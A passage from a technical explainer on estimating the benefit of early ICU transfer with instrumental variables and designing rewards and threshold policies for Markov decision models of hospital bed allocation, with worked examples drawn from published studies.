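Confounding can also make the ICU look better than it is. Doctors keep some patients out because intensive care would not help them, or because the patients have refused it. If the ward in the example also had 30 patients with terminal illnesses, 27 of whom died, ward mortality would rise to 6.5%, almost the same as in the ICU. Intensive care would then appear to make no difference because the two distortions cancel out, although it still halves the risk of death for the original 1,000 patients.

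Adjusting for severity, age and diagnosis helps only to the extent that the records contain the information doctors used to decide whom to transfer. A larger dataset with the same gaps would make the estimate more precise but leave it biased.

### Bed supply as a natural experiment

Researchers can estimate the effect of an early transfer despite missing information if something unrelated to the patient's illness, called an instrumental variable, also influences the transfer decision. In studies of intensive care, this is usually how full the ICU is, since doctors are more willing to transfer a borderline patient when beds are free.

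Suppose that a hospital transfers 30% of its patients when the ICU is quiet, and 8.0% of all its patients die. When the ICU is busy, it transfers 20% and 8.5% die. Per 1,000 patients, the quiet periods have 100 more transfers and five fewer deaths. If the extra transfers account for the whole difference in deaths, they prevent five deaths per 100 patients moved:

$$\frac{8.5\% - 8.0\%}{30\% - 20\%} = \frac{0.5}{10} = 0.05$$

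This is a 5-percentage-point reduction in risk. It applies only to the 10% of patients whose transfer depends on bed supply. Doctors transfer another 20% even when the ICU is busy and leave the other 70% on the ward even when it is quiet. The comparison doesn't measure how much either of these groups gains from the ICU.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Bed supply changes how many patients doctors transfer.
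- The patients who arrive in busy and quiet periods are equally ill on average. A flu epidemic that filled the ICU and also made the ward patients sicker would violate this.
- A busy ICU does not lead doctors to transfer anyone whom they would have left on the ward in a quiet period.
- Bed supply affects deaths only by changing who gets transferred (the exclusion restriction).

The exclusion restriction is the hardest assumption to defend because when the ICU is full, the wards are often overloaded too. Suppose that slower care on busy days causes three extra deaths per 1,000 patients, regardless of transfers. Then the missing transfers account for only two of the five extra deaths, and the true benefit is 2 points instead of 5. If worse ward care caused all five, transfers would have no benefit, but the formula would still give 5 points.

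Dividing by the change in transfers magnifies such errors. In the example, an error of 0.3 points in mortality becomes an error of 3 points in the estimated benefit. If bed supply changed the transfer rate by only 2 points instead of 10, the error would be 15 points. Economists call an instrument that affects treatment this little a weak instrument. The method also needs a lot of data. Researchers would need about 23,000 patients in each group to be reasonably confident that 8.5% and 8.0% differ at all.

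### Admission from the emergency department

Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *ICU Admission Control*, used ICU occupancy to study 70,133 patients who entered 15 Californian hospitals through the emergency department. Doctors sent 9.9% of them straight to the ICU and the rest to a lower level of care. The researchers counted an ICU as busy if its occupancy was above that unit's 95th percentile an hour before the patient left the emergency department. About 9% of the patients came when the ICU was busy, which cut their chance of ICU admission by 53%.

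Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of ICU admission with and without the instrument. In both cases, they adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis and two severity scores.

| Outcome | ICU patients compared with others, without the instrument | Estimated effect of ICU admission, with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | More likely | +1.6%, not significant |
| Readmission to hospital within two weeks | More likely | −32%, weak evidence (p < 0.1) |
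| Later transfer up to the ICU | Slightly less likely | −77% |
| Nights in hospital | More | −33% |

The percentages are relative changes. The reduction in hospital stay, for example, is about 1.2 nights. Without the instrument, ICU admission appeared to lengthen the stay, even after the adjustments. This would be expected if doctors admit patients who are sicker than their recorded scores suggest. Kim and colleagues give the example of a patient's cognitive state, which doctors can see but the data lack.

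Earlier studies had used ICU congestion as an instrument without accounting for crowding during the rest of the patient's stay, which could itself delay recovery and so violate the exclusion restriction. Kim and colleagues therefore controlled for the average occupancy of every unit the patient stayed in. This separates the two effects reasonably well, because occupancy at admission and average occupancy afterwards were only weakly correlated (0.24). However, an ICU admission changes which units a patient passes through, so average occupancy is partly a result of the decision under study, and controlling for it can introduce bias.

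They also checked other ways in which a full ICU might affect patients. Occupancy was unrelated to the severity of arriving patients' laboratory results, which makes an epidemic an unlikely explanation. Accounting for longer waits in the emergency department changed the results little. Congestion shortened ICU stays by 12% for patients recovering from planned surgery, but the researchers found no such effect among emergency patients. These checks make the results on length of stay and later transfers more credible, though no check can prove that an instrument is valid.

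Kim and colleagues found no significant effect on mortality, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. By a rough conversion of their confidence interval, a patient with a 4% risk of death on the ward could have a risk between about 2.3% and 6.9% in the ICU.

Another explanation they offer is that the estimate leaves out the patients with most to gain, because bed supply has little influence on whether those patients are admitted. Physicians told them that a shortage of beds rarely prevents admission if a patient is likely to die and the ICU could substantially lower that risk. The study also concerns the choice of a patient's first bed, whereas a proactive transfer policy applies to patients already on the ward.

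### Early transfer from the ward

In a 2018 study of the decision to transfer patients from the ward, Hu and colleagues compared patients who moved to the ICU within six hours of a risk score with patients who did not. The data record transfers but not the reasons for them, so some of the "proactive" transfers must have been patients who had just crashed. This matters less than it would in a simple comparison, because crashed patients go to the ICU whether or not it is busy and so have little influence on the estimate.

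The researchers used only the 10 pm scores. Nurse staffing is roughly constant through the day, but fewer doctors cover the wards at night, so they may prefer to send a borderline patient to the ICU, where staff can watch the patient more closely. They can do this only if a bed is free, so bed supply affects transfers more at night. A quiet ICU raised the chance of transfer by 122% in the night-time data, compared with 34% over the whole day.

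Hu and colleagues counted an ICU as busy when its occupancy was above its 90th percentile and quiet when it was below the 70th, and dropped the observations in between. They then used near-far matching, which pairs observations with similar recorded patient characteristics but very different ICU occupancy. They matched each busy-night observation with about five from quiet nights, for 85,208 observations in all. Matching reduces the need to extrapolate between dissimilar patients. It did not strengthen the instrument here, although it sometimes does. The F-statistic, the usual measure of instrument strength, fell from 13.9 to 10.8, just above the 10 that economists commonly require.

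In the matched data, early transfer reduced estimated hospital mortality from 2.6% to 0.1% and shortened the remaining stay by 33 hours. Both results were statistically significant. If the mortality estimate is right, early transfer would prevent about 96% of the deaths in a population where most patients have little need for intensive care. Hu and colleagues remark that the effect seems large for patients with such low mortality.

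How they calculated the average may be part of the explanation. The average covers all the patients in the sample, but the instrument provides evidence only about those whose transfer depends on bed supply. To extend the result to everyone else, the model assumes that the unrecorded influences on transfer and on death follow a joint normal distribution. If they do not, the average could be far off even with a perfect instrument. Kim and colleagues' mortality model makes the same assumption.

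The estimate is also sensitive to small differences between busy and quiet nights. Only 6.7% of stays included a transfer from the ward or transitional care, so a quiet ICU probably changed the transfer rate on a given night by no more than about 3 percentage points. Under the simple formula above, a mortality difference of 0.08 percentage points between busy and quiet nights, or eight deaths per 10,000 patients, could produce the whole estimated benefit even if it were unrelated to transfers. Hu and colleagues use a more elaborate model, but it relies on the same comparison. They found almost no relation between occupancy and recorded severity, which suggests that ward patients were similarly ill on busy and quiet nights but doesn't show that they received similar care.

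Hu and colleagues also used the model to predict mortality for five ranges of the risk score:

| Predicted risk of deterioration within 12 hours | Death after an unplanned transfer | Death after a proactive transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 15.42% | 0.01% |
| 3% to 6% | 27.34% | 0.06% |
| 6% to 10% | 34.02% | 0.37% |
| 10% to 14% | 37.57% | 1.95% |
| 14% or more | 41.70% | 30.00% |

Subtracting one column from the other would repeat the mistake of subtracting 0.09% from 47.61%. About nine in ten ward patients arrive in the lowest range. If 15.42% of everyone in that range died without an early transfer, average mortality would be far above the 2.6% that the model predicts for patients left on the ward. The middle column must therefore cover a much sicker group, presumably the patients who crashed. Even so, every figure in that column is below the 47.61% that Grand-Clément and colleagues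 use for all crashes at the same hospitals.

The bottom row matters most for a threshold policy because such a policy always includes the sickest patients. Predicted mortality after a proactive transfer rises from 1.95% to 30%. Either the ICU can do much less for these patients, or the estimate is unreliable because fewer than 1% of the observations are in this range. Hu and colleagues also did a separate calculation for neurological patients at one large hospital. They found the largest mortality benefits in the three highest ranges, but with wide confidence intervals. Their results do not establish whether the sickest patients gain more from early transfer than those just below them.

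### Which patients the evidence covers

The evidence is strongest for borderline patients, whom doctors would move to the ICU if a bed were free and would otherwise keep on the ward. Both studies suggest intensive care shortens their hospital stay. Only Hu and colleagues found lower mortality, and the size of their estimate is hard to believe. Borderline patients are not rare. In *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes*, which uses the same 70,133 stays as Kim and colleagues, a third of patients were admitted when more than 90% of ICU beds were occupied.

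The case for moving low-risk patients is much weaker. Hu and colleagues report a statistically significant mortality benefit even in the lowest range of scores, but they expect the true effect for these patients to be very small or zero. An ICU stay also has risks, such as catching an infection from another patient. Neither study supports transferring people who are too ill to benefit or who have refused intensive care.

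A new policy may also transfer patients whom no previous doctor would have transferred. In the invented hospital, doctors leave 70% of patients on the ward even when the ICU is quiet. If a model recommends transferring 40% of all patients, at least a quarter of them must come from that 70%, and comparing busy and quiet periods does not measure how much they would benefit. This is a serious problem for a policy with a low threshold, because its purpose is to transfer patients whom doctors currently leave on the ward.

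Kim and colleagues considered it unethical to randomise individual patients to the ICU or the ward. The French ICE-CUB 2 trial randomised hospitals instead. Some adopted a programme to promote systematic ICU admission for critically ill patients aged 75 or over who came to the emergency department and had previously been in fairly good condition, while the others continued their usual practice. The programme substantially increased ICU admissions but did not improve survival at six months. This shows that admitting more patients who seem likely to benefit does not necessarily save lives. The trial does not refute the case for proactive transfer, though, because it did not cover younger patients or ward patients whose scores were rising.

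Modellers can allow for this uncertainty by varying the assumed benefit of early transfer. They can keep the estimated risk on the ward fixed and recompute the policy assuming that early transfer prevents none, a quarter or half of the deaths that would follow a crash, with separate values for the sickest patients. If the recommended threshold changes within that range, the records are not enough to set it, even if they give precise estimates of the transition probabilities.

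## Setting the rewards

When researchers choose the rewards in an MDP, they decide how much ICU capacity a reduction in a patient's risk of death is worth. They would have to make this decision even if they knew exactly how much an early transfer lowers that risk.

The reward has to account for the patient's survival, their time in hospital and the harm to other patients who cannot use the bed. Leaving one of these out can produce absurd policies. A model that only penalised crashes on the ward would transfer everyone to the ICU, because a patient in the ICU cannot crash on the ward. If it only penalised days in hospital, an early death would score as well as a quick discharge. If it counted only the survival of the patient under review, it would fill the last ICU bed even for a tiny benefit to that patient.

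A reward is misspecified when its numerical values do not match the hospital's goals. The algorithm then finds the best policy for the wrong goal, and the mistake does not show up in the calculation.

### The values in the Kaiser model

Grand-Clément and colleagues give each ending a value:

| Course of the stay | Patient recovers | Patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| On the ward throughout | 250 | 30 |
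| Proactive transfer | 190 | 10 |
| Crash, then ICU | 160 | 20 |

For the same outcome, the rewards are highest for the course that uses the least intensive care, which explains the order of the three recoveries. The rewards for death are less consistent, because the theoretical part of the 2020 version ranks death after a proactive transfer above death after a crash, but its numerical values reverse that order. Swapping the two death rewards, 10 and 20, would lower the value of a crash by about 5% and barely change the value of a transfer, since almost no transferred patients die in the model. Anyone who reuses the values should still compare them with the 2023 journal version.

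The model needs a single reward for each exit from the ward, so the researchers weight these values by the probabilities of death discussed in the previous section:

$$\text{transfer: } 0.9991 \times 190 + 0.0009 \times 10 \approx 189.8$$

$$\text{crash: } 0.5239 \times 160 + 0.4761 \times 20 \approx 93.3$$

Each six-hour period on the ward also earns 100. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, an endless stay would earn a discounted total of 100/(1 − 0.95) = 2,000. Grand-Clément and colleagues also divide the rewards for the endings by 1 − 0.95 to put them on the same scale, so a recovery on the ward is worth 5,000.

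These numbers contain value judgements that are easy to miss. Before scaling, a death on the ward scores 220 points lower than a recovery there. Transferring a patient who would have recovered on the ward anyway lowers the reward by 60 points. Timing aside, four unnecessary transfers (240 points) therefore count as worse than one death (220 points). A hospital might reject that trade-off if someone stated it openly.

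The discount factor also puts a price on time. Suppose a patient is certain to recover on the ward in three days, or 12 steps. Before scaling, waiting is worth

$$100\,(1-0.95^{12}) + 250 \times 0.95^{12} \approx 181$$

and transferring the patient now is worth

$$100\,(1-0.95) + 189.8 \times 0.95 \approx 185$$

The model would transfer this patient, who does not need intensive care. The reward for a transfer arrives after one step, however long the patient then stays in hospital, while the reward for recovery on the ward is discounted at every step until the patient recovers. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the terminal rewards rescaled to match, the model would choose transfer only if recovery on the ward took more than about 13 days.

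Grand-Clément and colleagues use the single-patient model mainly to find unfavourable transition probabilities, which they then test in their hospital simulation. They do not offer the model's threshold as direct advice to hospitals. A hospital that wanted to use such a model for its own decisions would have to justify the numbers in it.

### Why an ordering is not enough

Because the exact values are hard to estimate, Grand-Clément and colleagues base their theory on the order of the rewards. Combined with some conditions on how risk rises with the severity score, that order is enough to prove that a threshold policy is optimal, but not to determine where the threshold should be.

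An invented example with only one severity state shows why. At each step, a patient who waits stays in the same state with probability 0.90, crashes with probability 0.02, recovers with probability 0.075 and dies with probability 0.005. Recovery is worth 100, a crash 50 and death 0. There is no discounting and no reward for time on the ward. If $V$ is the value of waiting, then

$$V = 0.90V + 0.02 \times 50 + 0.075 \times 100 + 0.005 \times 0$$

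Subtracting $0.90V$ from both sides gives $0.10V = 8.5$, so $V = 85$. These patients' eventual outcomes give the same answer, since 75% recover, 20% crash and 5% die on the ward. If a transfer is worth 84, waiting is the best policy.

Suppose the hospital values a crash at 40 instead of 50. Waiting is then worth 8.3/0.10 = 83, and the best policy is to transfer. The order of the rewards and the probabilities have not changed. More patient records would not show which policy is right, because the disagreement is about how to value a crash.

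A crash can reasonably be valued at either 50 or 40. If half of the patients who crash die, death scores 0 and survival always scores 100, the expected value of a crash is 50. It falls to 40 if the modeller gives survivors of a crash 80 because they spend so long in intensive care.

Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge that the Kaiser model's thresholds also depend heavily on the rewards. They prove that, under their conditions, the best policy goes from transferring nobody to transferring everybody as the reward for transfer rises from zero to the reward for recovery on the ward. In their sensitivity analysis, they vary the value of recovery on the ward from 240 to 260 and that of recovery after a proactive transfer from 180 to 200. They report that the simulated hospital results were fairly consistent across different rewards. However, those ranges are narrow, and the analysis does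 not vary the value of a crash, which decided the outcome in the one-state example.

### A transfer reward that depends on the policy

The reward for a transfer is particularly hard to set because it depends on how many other patients the hospital transfers. Moving one patient into a half-empty ICU harms nobody, but if staff follow a policy that moves a quarter of all ward patients, the same transfer may force another patient out of the ICU early. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that the reward should therefore reflect the congestion the policy creates.

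This can keep the calculation from settling on a policy. In the one-state example with a crash worth 50, waiting is worth 85. Suppose a transfer is worth 88 when transfers are rare but only 82 when the hospital transfers everyone in that state. A modeller who starts with 88 gets a policy of transferring everyone, which fills the ICU and lowers the value of a transfer to 82. The best policy is then to transfer nobody, which empties the beds and brings the value back to 88. The sensible policy is to transfer patients until one more transfer is worth exactly 85, the same as waiting. No fixed rule for that state can express this, so the modeller has to include the limit on beds in the calculation.

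A single transfer reward also doesn't reflect how long each patient needs the bed. In the appendix of the Kaiser paper, the average hospital stay after a proactive transfer ranges from 0.85 days at score 1 to 3.77 days at score 10. In the hospital simulation, patients spend part of that stay in the ICU. The sickest patients therefore tend to need a bed for longer, but they may also benefit more from it. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that their threshold result extends to rewards that differ by score if its conditions are broadened to match.

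### Rewarding pain relief without survival

Researchers sometimes leave survival out of the reward because they want to optimise something that clinicians can observe every hour. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* tests the effects of this choice using data from 30,087 adults in MIMIC-IV. The algorithm uses each patient's history to recommend hourly doses of opioids, benzodiazepines and the sedatives propofol and dexmedetomidine.

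The researchers trained two policies with a reward of this form:

$$r_t = -\,w_p \cdot \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{p_t}{p_{\max}} \;-\; w_m \cdot m \cdot \mathbb{1}[t = T-1]$$

Here $p_t$ is the pain the patient reports in hour $t$, $p_{\max}$ is the top of the pain scale and $T$ is the length of the stay in hours. The outcome $m$ is 1 if the patient dies by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. The last factor applies the penalty for death only in the final hour. For the first policy, the researchers set $w_m$ to 0, so only pain counted. For the second, they made $w_m$ ten times $w_p$. They also penalised both policies for choosing doses far from those clinicians had given.

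No patient was dosed by either policy, so the researchers measured how closely the clinicians' doses agreed with each policy in the test stays, a fifth of the total. They then calculated the rank correlation between agreement and death, which runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.119 for the pain-only policy, meaning that patients whose treatment resembled the policy died slightly more often. For the joint policy it was −0.316, so closer agreement was associated with fewer deaths. Both correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Closer agreement with either policy was also associated with less reported pain, more strongly for the joint policy, so in these data adding the penalty for death did not appear to reduce pain relief.

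The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol than clinicians had given, while the joint policy recommended fewer opioids and more propofol. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so both must have relied on signs of these illnesses in the patients' histories.

This pattern suggests another explanation for the correlations. The pain-only policy tended to reinforce the doses typical of patients with more illnesses, and such patients are more likely to die whatever doses they receive. Agreement with the policy could therefore be associated with death without causing it. Similarly, treatment that resembled the joint policy may have been more common among healthier patients. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and the effects as modest, and say that confounding may explain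 the associations. The study shows that changing the reward can change the recommendations for the most fragile patients, but not how either policy would affect the number of deaths.

The tenfold weight on death is also smaller in practice, because the algorithm discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 each hour and applies the penalty for death only at the end. At the start of a week-long stay, death therefore counts for slightly less than four times the worst possible pain.

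A transfer model could go wrong in a similar way if its reward counted only crashes avoided or ICU days saved. Adding a term for survival helps, but the modeller then has to choose its weight.

### Shaping the reward and testing several versions

A reward based only on survival gives an algorithm little to learn from, because it comes once per patient and often long after the decisions that affected the outcome. Modellers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, for example for better blood oxygen, a practice called reward shaping.

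One form of shaping is safe in principle. The modeller gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it looks, with a score of 0 for every ending, and adds the following to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\lambda\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole stay, the additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the patient's first state. Clinicians' later decisions can't change that amount, so the best policy stays the same. A bonus of one point for every hour with good oxygen levels can change the best policy, because a patient kept in the ICU for a week would earn more points than one who recovers and leaves after two days.

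If a modeller rewards interim results in their own right, deciding how much weight to give them is another value judgement. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how much that weight matters for ventilator settings. They used 1,118 COVID-19 admissions from a database covering 25 Dutch ICUs. The interim rewards measured how well the lungs took up oxygen and removed carbon dioxide. The final reward combined death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital.

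The researchers trained 69,120 models, using six weightings between the two parts, from 0.25 to 8. They derived two policies from each model, one unrestricted and one that allowed only small changes to the current settings. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in a first evaluation on past records. The researchers then evaluated each of these with the five weightings it had not been trained on, and 44% no longer did well. A developer who had used only one weighting could have chosen any of the policies in that 44% without noticing the problem.

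A policy can pass the test and still be unsafe. One model's policies were positive in every evaluation and ranked in the top tenth, yet the model had an unexplained bias against one combination of pressure and oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues argue that this bias could rule it out for clinical use. All six rewards used the same components, so changing the weights would not correct a component that poorly measured what patients need. For example, the researchers used length of stay as a stand-in for quality of life because they lacked data from after discharge.

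For ICU transfer, a modeller could vary the values assigned to a crash, a death and an occupied bed over the range that clinicians consider reasonable, and check which patients' recommendations change. The modeller could also optimise over the whole range at once. If the recommendation for a group of patients changes within the range, the model's result for them is inconclusive, and the decision should remain with the clinicians.

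### Inferring the reward from clinicians' choices

Another option is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes clinicians' recorded decisions and looks for a reward that would explain them. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied the method to decisions about taking ICU patients off a ventilator and how much propofol to give them, using 707 admissions from MIMIC-III. The reward had seven parts, including stable vital signs, successful removal of the breathing tube and having to put the tube back. The researchers chose these parts in advance and used the data only to find each part's weight.

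Their method assumes that clinicians usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest value. If $R$ is the unknown reward, the probability that a clinician chooses action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of an action followed by the best decisions under $R$, and a larger $\alpha$ means that clinicians choose the best action more reliably. The algorithm tries a set of weights, computes the values and checks how probable they make the recorded decisions. It repeats this many times and favours the weights that explain the decisions best.

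The resulting policy chose the same action as the clinicians in 53.9% of cases. A policy trained with seven equal weights matched them in 53.5%, although the inferred weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Policies trained with three randomly chosen sets of weights matched them in only 14.1% to 23.5%. The data could rule out some rewards but barely distinguish the inferred weights from equal ones. Yu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the inferred weights as evidence of what doctors prioritize.

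This ambiguity is inherent in the problem. In the one-state example, the value of waiting is $75 + 0.2c$, where $c$ is the value of a crash. If a transfer is worth 84 and a doctor waits, an observer can conclude that $c$ is at least 45, but the choice is equally consistent with $c = 50$ and $c = 90$. If the doctor waited only because no bed was free, that conclusion doesn't follow.

Yu and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They first tried apprenticeship learning, which adjusts the reward until the learned policy produces the same average results as the experts, but it never converged. They attribute this to features such as length of stay, which also depend on things like a shortage of ICU beds. A reward inferred from past transfers would have the same problem, because it would mix what doctors wanted with what the hospital had room for.

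An inferred reward can also preserve clinicians' mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested their policy on a group of patients who were intubated more than once, which they attribute to wrong decisions. The policy matched 63.4% of the sedative doses in that group, compared with 44.5% among patients who were intubated once and had successful breathing trials. The researchers also excluded patients who were not successfully discharged, so one could learn little from the data about how doctors weigh a risk of death against other goals.

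The inferred weights are also hard to interpret because the paper's formula may contain a misprint. Continued time on the ventilator has the largest weight, 0.28. Yu and colleagues call this term a cost, but the formula adds it to the reward. If the program used the formula as printed, the result would mean that doctors value keeping patients on the ventilator, the opposite of the paper's interpretation. Hospitals can use an inferred reward to start a discussion with clinicians, but they should not adopt it as a goal without that discussion.

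### Showing the trade-off instead of one total

Modellers can also calculate the main outcomes separately for each possible policy and let the hospital choose, rather than combining everything into one number. Simha and colleagues do this for ICU discharge, reporting deaths and ICU days separately. Bai et al. plot an efficiency frontier for ICU admission and discharge, a curve of the policies that no alternative beats on both medical and monetary goals. Starting from the lowest-cost policy, they find that a hospital could reduce expected mortality significantly for little extra money, which a single total would have hidden.

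The Kaiser hospital simulation gives a similar curve for 11 threshold policies, from transferring everyone to transferring nobody. Lowering the threshold generally reduces mortality and raises average ICU occupancy. Grand-Clément and colleagues imagine a manager who wants the lowest mortality with an average occupancy of no more than 72%. Using the estimated probabilities, the manager would choose a threshold of 5. With the reward values given above, the best threshold in the single-patient model is 6, which transfers well under half as many patients. Much of the difference arises because the manager limits average occupancy, while the single-patient model subtracts points for every transfer.

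A curve can also reveal policies that no weighted total would select. Take three invented policies:

| Policy | Hospital mortality | Average ICU occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 68% |
| B | 2.8% | 72% |
| C | 2.4% | 74% |

Suppose the hospital scores each policy by its mortality rate plus a penalty of $w$ for each percentage point of occupancy, and chooses the policy with the lowest score. B beats A only if $w$ is below 0.05 and beats C only if $w$ is above 0.2, so no value of $w$ makes B the best. Yet a hospital that cannot go above 72% occupancy would want B, because it has the lowest mortality of the policies within that limit.

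The curve's reliability depends on the estimates behind it. If early transfer prevents fewer deaths than the Kaiser model assumes, lowering the threshold will use extra beds but reduce mortality less than the curve suggests. Two policies can also have the same average occupancy while one fills the ICU much more often, so Grand-Clément and colleagues also plot how often each policy leads to demand-driven discharges.

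## Computing a transfer policy when beds are limited

Once modellers have chosen the states, transition probabilities and rewards, a computer can find the best policy for a single patient almost instantly. Bed limits make the problem much harder, because the best decision for one patient then depends on everyone else who might need the ICU.

### Value iteration step by step

The invented patient with two severity scores shows how value iteration works. As before, recovery earns 100, a crash 50 and death 0, and transfer is worth 79.2 at either score. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the current guesses for the values of the two scores, waiting is worth

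$$W_1 = 0.99\,(0.80V_1 + 0.05V_2 + 14.5)$$

$$W_2 = 0.99\,(0.15V_1 + 0.55V_2 + 15)$$

The constants are the rewards from leaving the ward in the next six hours, weighted by their probabilities. At score 1, for example, the constant is 0.01 × 50 + 0.14 × 100 = 14.5.

The computer starts with the guesses $V_1 = V_2 = 0$. In each round it calculates $W_1$ and $W_2$, then replaces each $V_i$ with the larger of $W_i$ and 79.2.

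| Round | Waiting at score 1 | Waiting at score 2 | Best action at 1 | Best action at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 14.9 | Transfer | Transfer |
| 2 | 81.0 | 69.7 | Wait | Transfer |
| 3 | 82.4 | 70.0 | Wait | Transfer |
| 30 | 87.9 | 71.0 | Wait | Transfer |

In round 1, waiting looks very bad because the calculation covers only one step and assigns no value to patients still on the ward at the end of it. Each later round adds one more step. The policy is already right in round 2, although the values take until about round 30 to settle. They always settle because each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. With the ten Kaiser scores, a round requires only ten such comparisons.

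### When a threshold policy is best

Value iteration can return any pattern of transfers, including one that skips a score. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some threshold policy is optimal if two main conditions hold. They define the "outside option" at score $i$ as the expected reward from leaving the ward in the next step:

$$out(i) = T_{i,CR}\,r_{CR} + T_{i,RL}\,r_{RL} + T_{i,D}\,r_D$$

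The first condition is that this never rises with severity:

$$out(i) \ge out(i+1)$$

The second is that sicker patients leave the ward sufficiently faster:

$$\frac{r_W + \lambda r_{PT}}{r_W + \lambda r_{RL}} \ge \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} T_{i+1,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} T_{ij}}$$

The right-hand side compares two neighbouring scores by the chance that a patient is still on the ward after six hours. Another, milder assumption is that recovering after one period is at least as good as staying on the ward forever.

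The proof is by induction on the rounds of value iteration. The first round's policy is to transfer everyone, which is a threshold policy. If one round produces a threshold policy, the conditions ensure that in the next round, whenever waiting is worth no more than transfer at score $i$, the same is true at score $i+1$. Every round therefore produces a threshold policy, and the limit is also a threshold policy.

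The second condition is demanding because the proof allows for a case where a patient at score $i$ who stays on the ward does only as well as a transferred patient, while one at score $i+1$ recovers immediately. With the Kaiser reward values, the left-hand side is about 0.76, so the chance of remaining on the ward would have to fall by about a quarter from each score to the next. At score 10, that chance could be no more than 9%.

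Grand-Clément and colleagues report that their data satisfy the conditions, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If the proportions they list for the ten scores describe how patients spend their time on the ward, the condition would limit the average ward stay to about 15 hours, but the recorded average for patients who never entered the ICU was 81 hours. Anyone who relies on the theorem should recheck the condition against the actual transition table.

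A threshold policy can still be best when the conditions fail. Both fail for the two-score patient: the outside option rises from 14.5 to 15, and the chance of remaining on the ward falls from 0.85 to 0.70, slightly less than the second condition requires. Yet the best policy is to transfer at score 2 only. This is due to another property: when the possible results of a step are ranked as recovery, score 1, score 2, crash and death, the sicker patient is more likely to end up below any given point in the ranking. Waiting is therefore worth less at score 2, while transfer is worth the same. With only ten scores, modellers can also compute the best policy and check whether it has a threshold.

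Grand-Clément and colleagues give a two-score example in which it does not. At score 1, the less severe state, a patient who waits recovers with probability 0.3, dies with probability 0.3 and moves to score 2 with probability 0.4. At score 2, the patient recovers with probability 0.3, crashes with probability 0.4 and dies with probability 0.3. Each period on the ward earns 1.6, recovery 3, a crash 2, death 1.5 and transfer 2. (Their list of parameters gives 2.15 for transfer, but their calculation uses 2.) The outside options are

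$$out(1) = 0.3 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 1.35$$

$$out(2) = 0.3 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 2.15$$

so the first condition fails. With a discount factor of 0.01, transfer is worth 1.6 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.62 at either score. Waiting at score 2 is worth 1.6 + 0.01 × 2.15 = 1.6215, which is slightly better. Waiting at score 1 is worth

$$1.6 + 0.01\,(0.4 \times 1.6215 + 1.35) = 1.619986$$

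which is slightly worse. The best policy transfers the less severe patient and leaves the sicker one on the ward.

The example depends on a discount factor that gives future rewards almost no weight, and Grand-Clément and colleagues say that a hospital would use a much higher one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same rewards, the best policy would be to transfer nobody. A more realistic exception is a patient too ill for the ICU to help. Suppose transfer is worth 75 and waiting 60 at score 9, but transfer is worth 28 and waiting 30 at score 10, because most patients at score 10 die either way. A hospital should then transfer at 9 and not at 10, which is a policy that a model cannot produce if it gives every transfer the same reward.

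### A price for a bed

A model that tracked every ward patient could account for competition for beds directly, but it would be enormous. With ten scores and 20 patients, there are $10^{20}$ possible combinations. Even if the model only counts how many patients have each score, there are about 10 million, not including patients already in the ICU.

Grand-Clément and colleagues connect the single-patient model to a model with $N$ patients in which the hospital can transfer no more than $m$ at once. They replace the limit with a charge $\mu$ for each transfer, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation. Once a charge takes the place of the shared limit, nothing else links the patients, and the large problem splits into $N$ small ones. In each, the value of transfer becomes

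$$r_W + \lambda\Big(r_{PT} - \frac{\mu}{\lambda}\Big)$$

This is the single-patient model with a lower reward for transfer, so the reduction acts as a price for a bed.

In the two-score example, the hospital should transfer a patient at score 2 as long as the penalty for using a bed is below about 19.5 points. Above that, the transfer's value minus the penalty is less than about 59.7, which is what the patient can expect from waiting at every review. At score 1, waiting is better even with no penalty.

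More free beds lower the threshold because they lower the price. Suppose three patients would gain 20, 8 and 3 points from a transfer, before any charge. With one bed, a price between 8 and 20 selects only the first patient. With two beds, a price between 3 and 8 selects the first two, and with three beds, a price below 3 selects all three. If patients with lower severity scores gain less, the hospital therefore transfers patients with lower scores as more beds become available. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, in their model, neither the best price nor the threshold rises as $m$ increases.

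The penalty enforces the limit only on average over time, so more than $m$ patients may qualify for transfer on some days. The limit is also a fixed number of simultaneous transfers, so it doesn't change with the number of free beds. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, policies whose thresholds changed with the number of free beds performed about as well as those with fixed thresholds.

### Simulating the whole hospital

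The Kaiser hospital simulation includes the crowding that the single-patient model leaves out. The ward has unlimited space, but the ICU has a fixed number of beds. Patients enter the ICU in four ways: direct admission from outside the ward, transfer after a crash, readmission, and proactive transfer. Those admitted directly stay in hospital for 5.49 days on average and spend about half of that time in the ICU.

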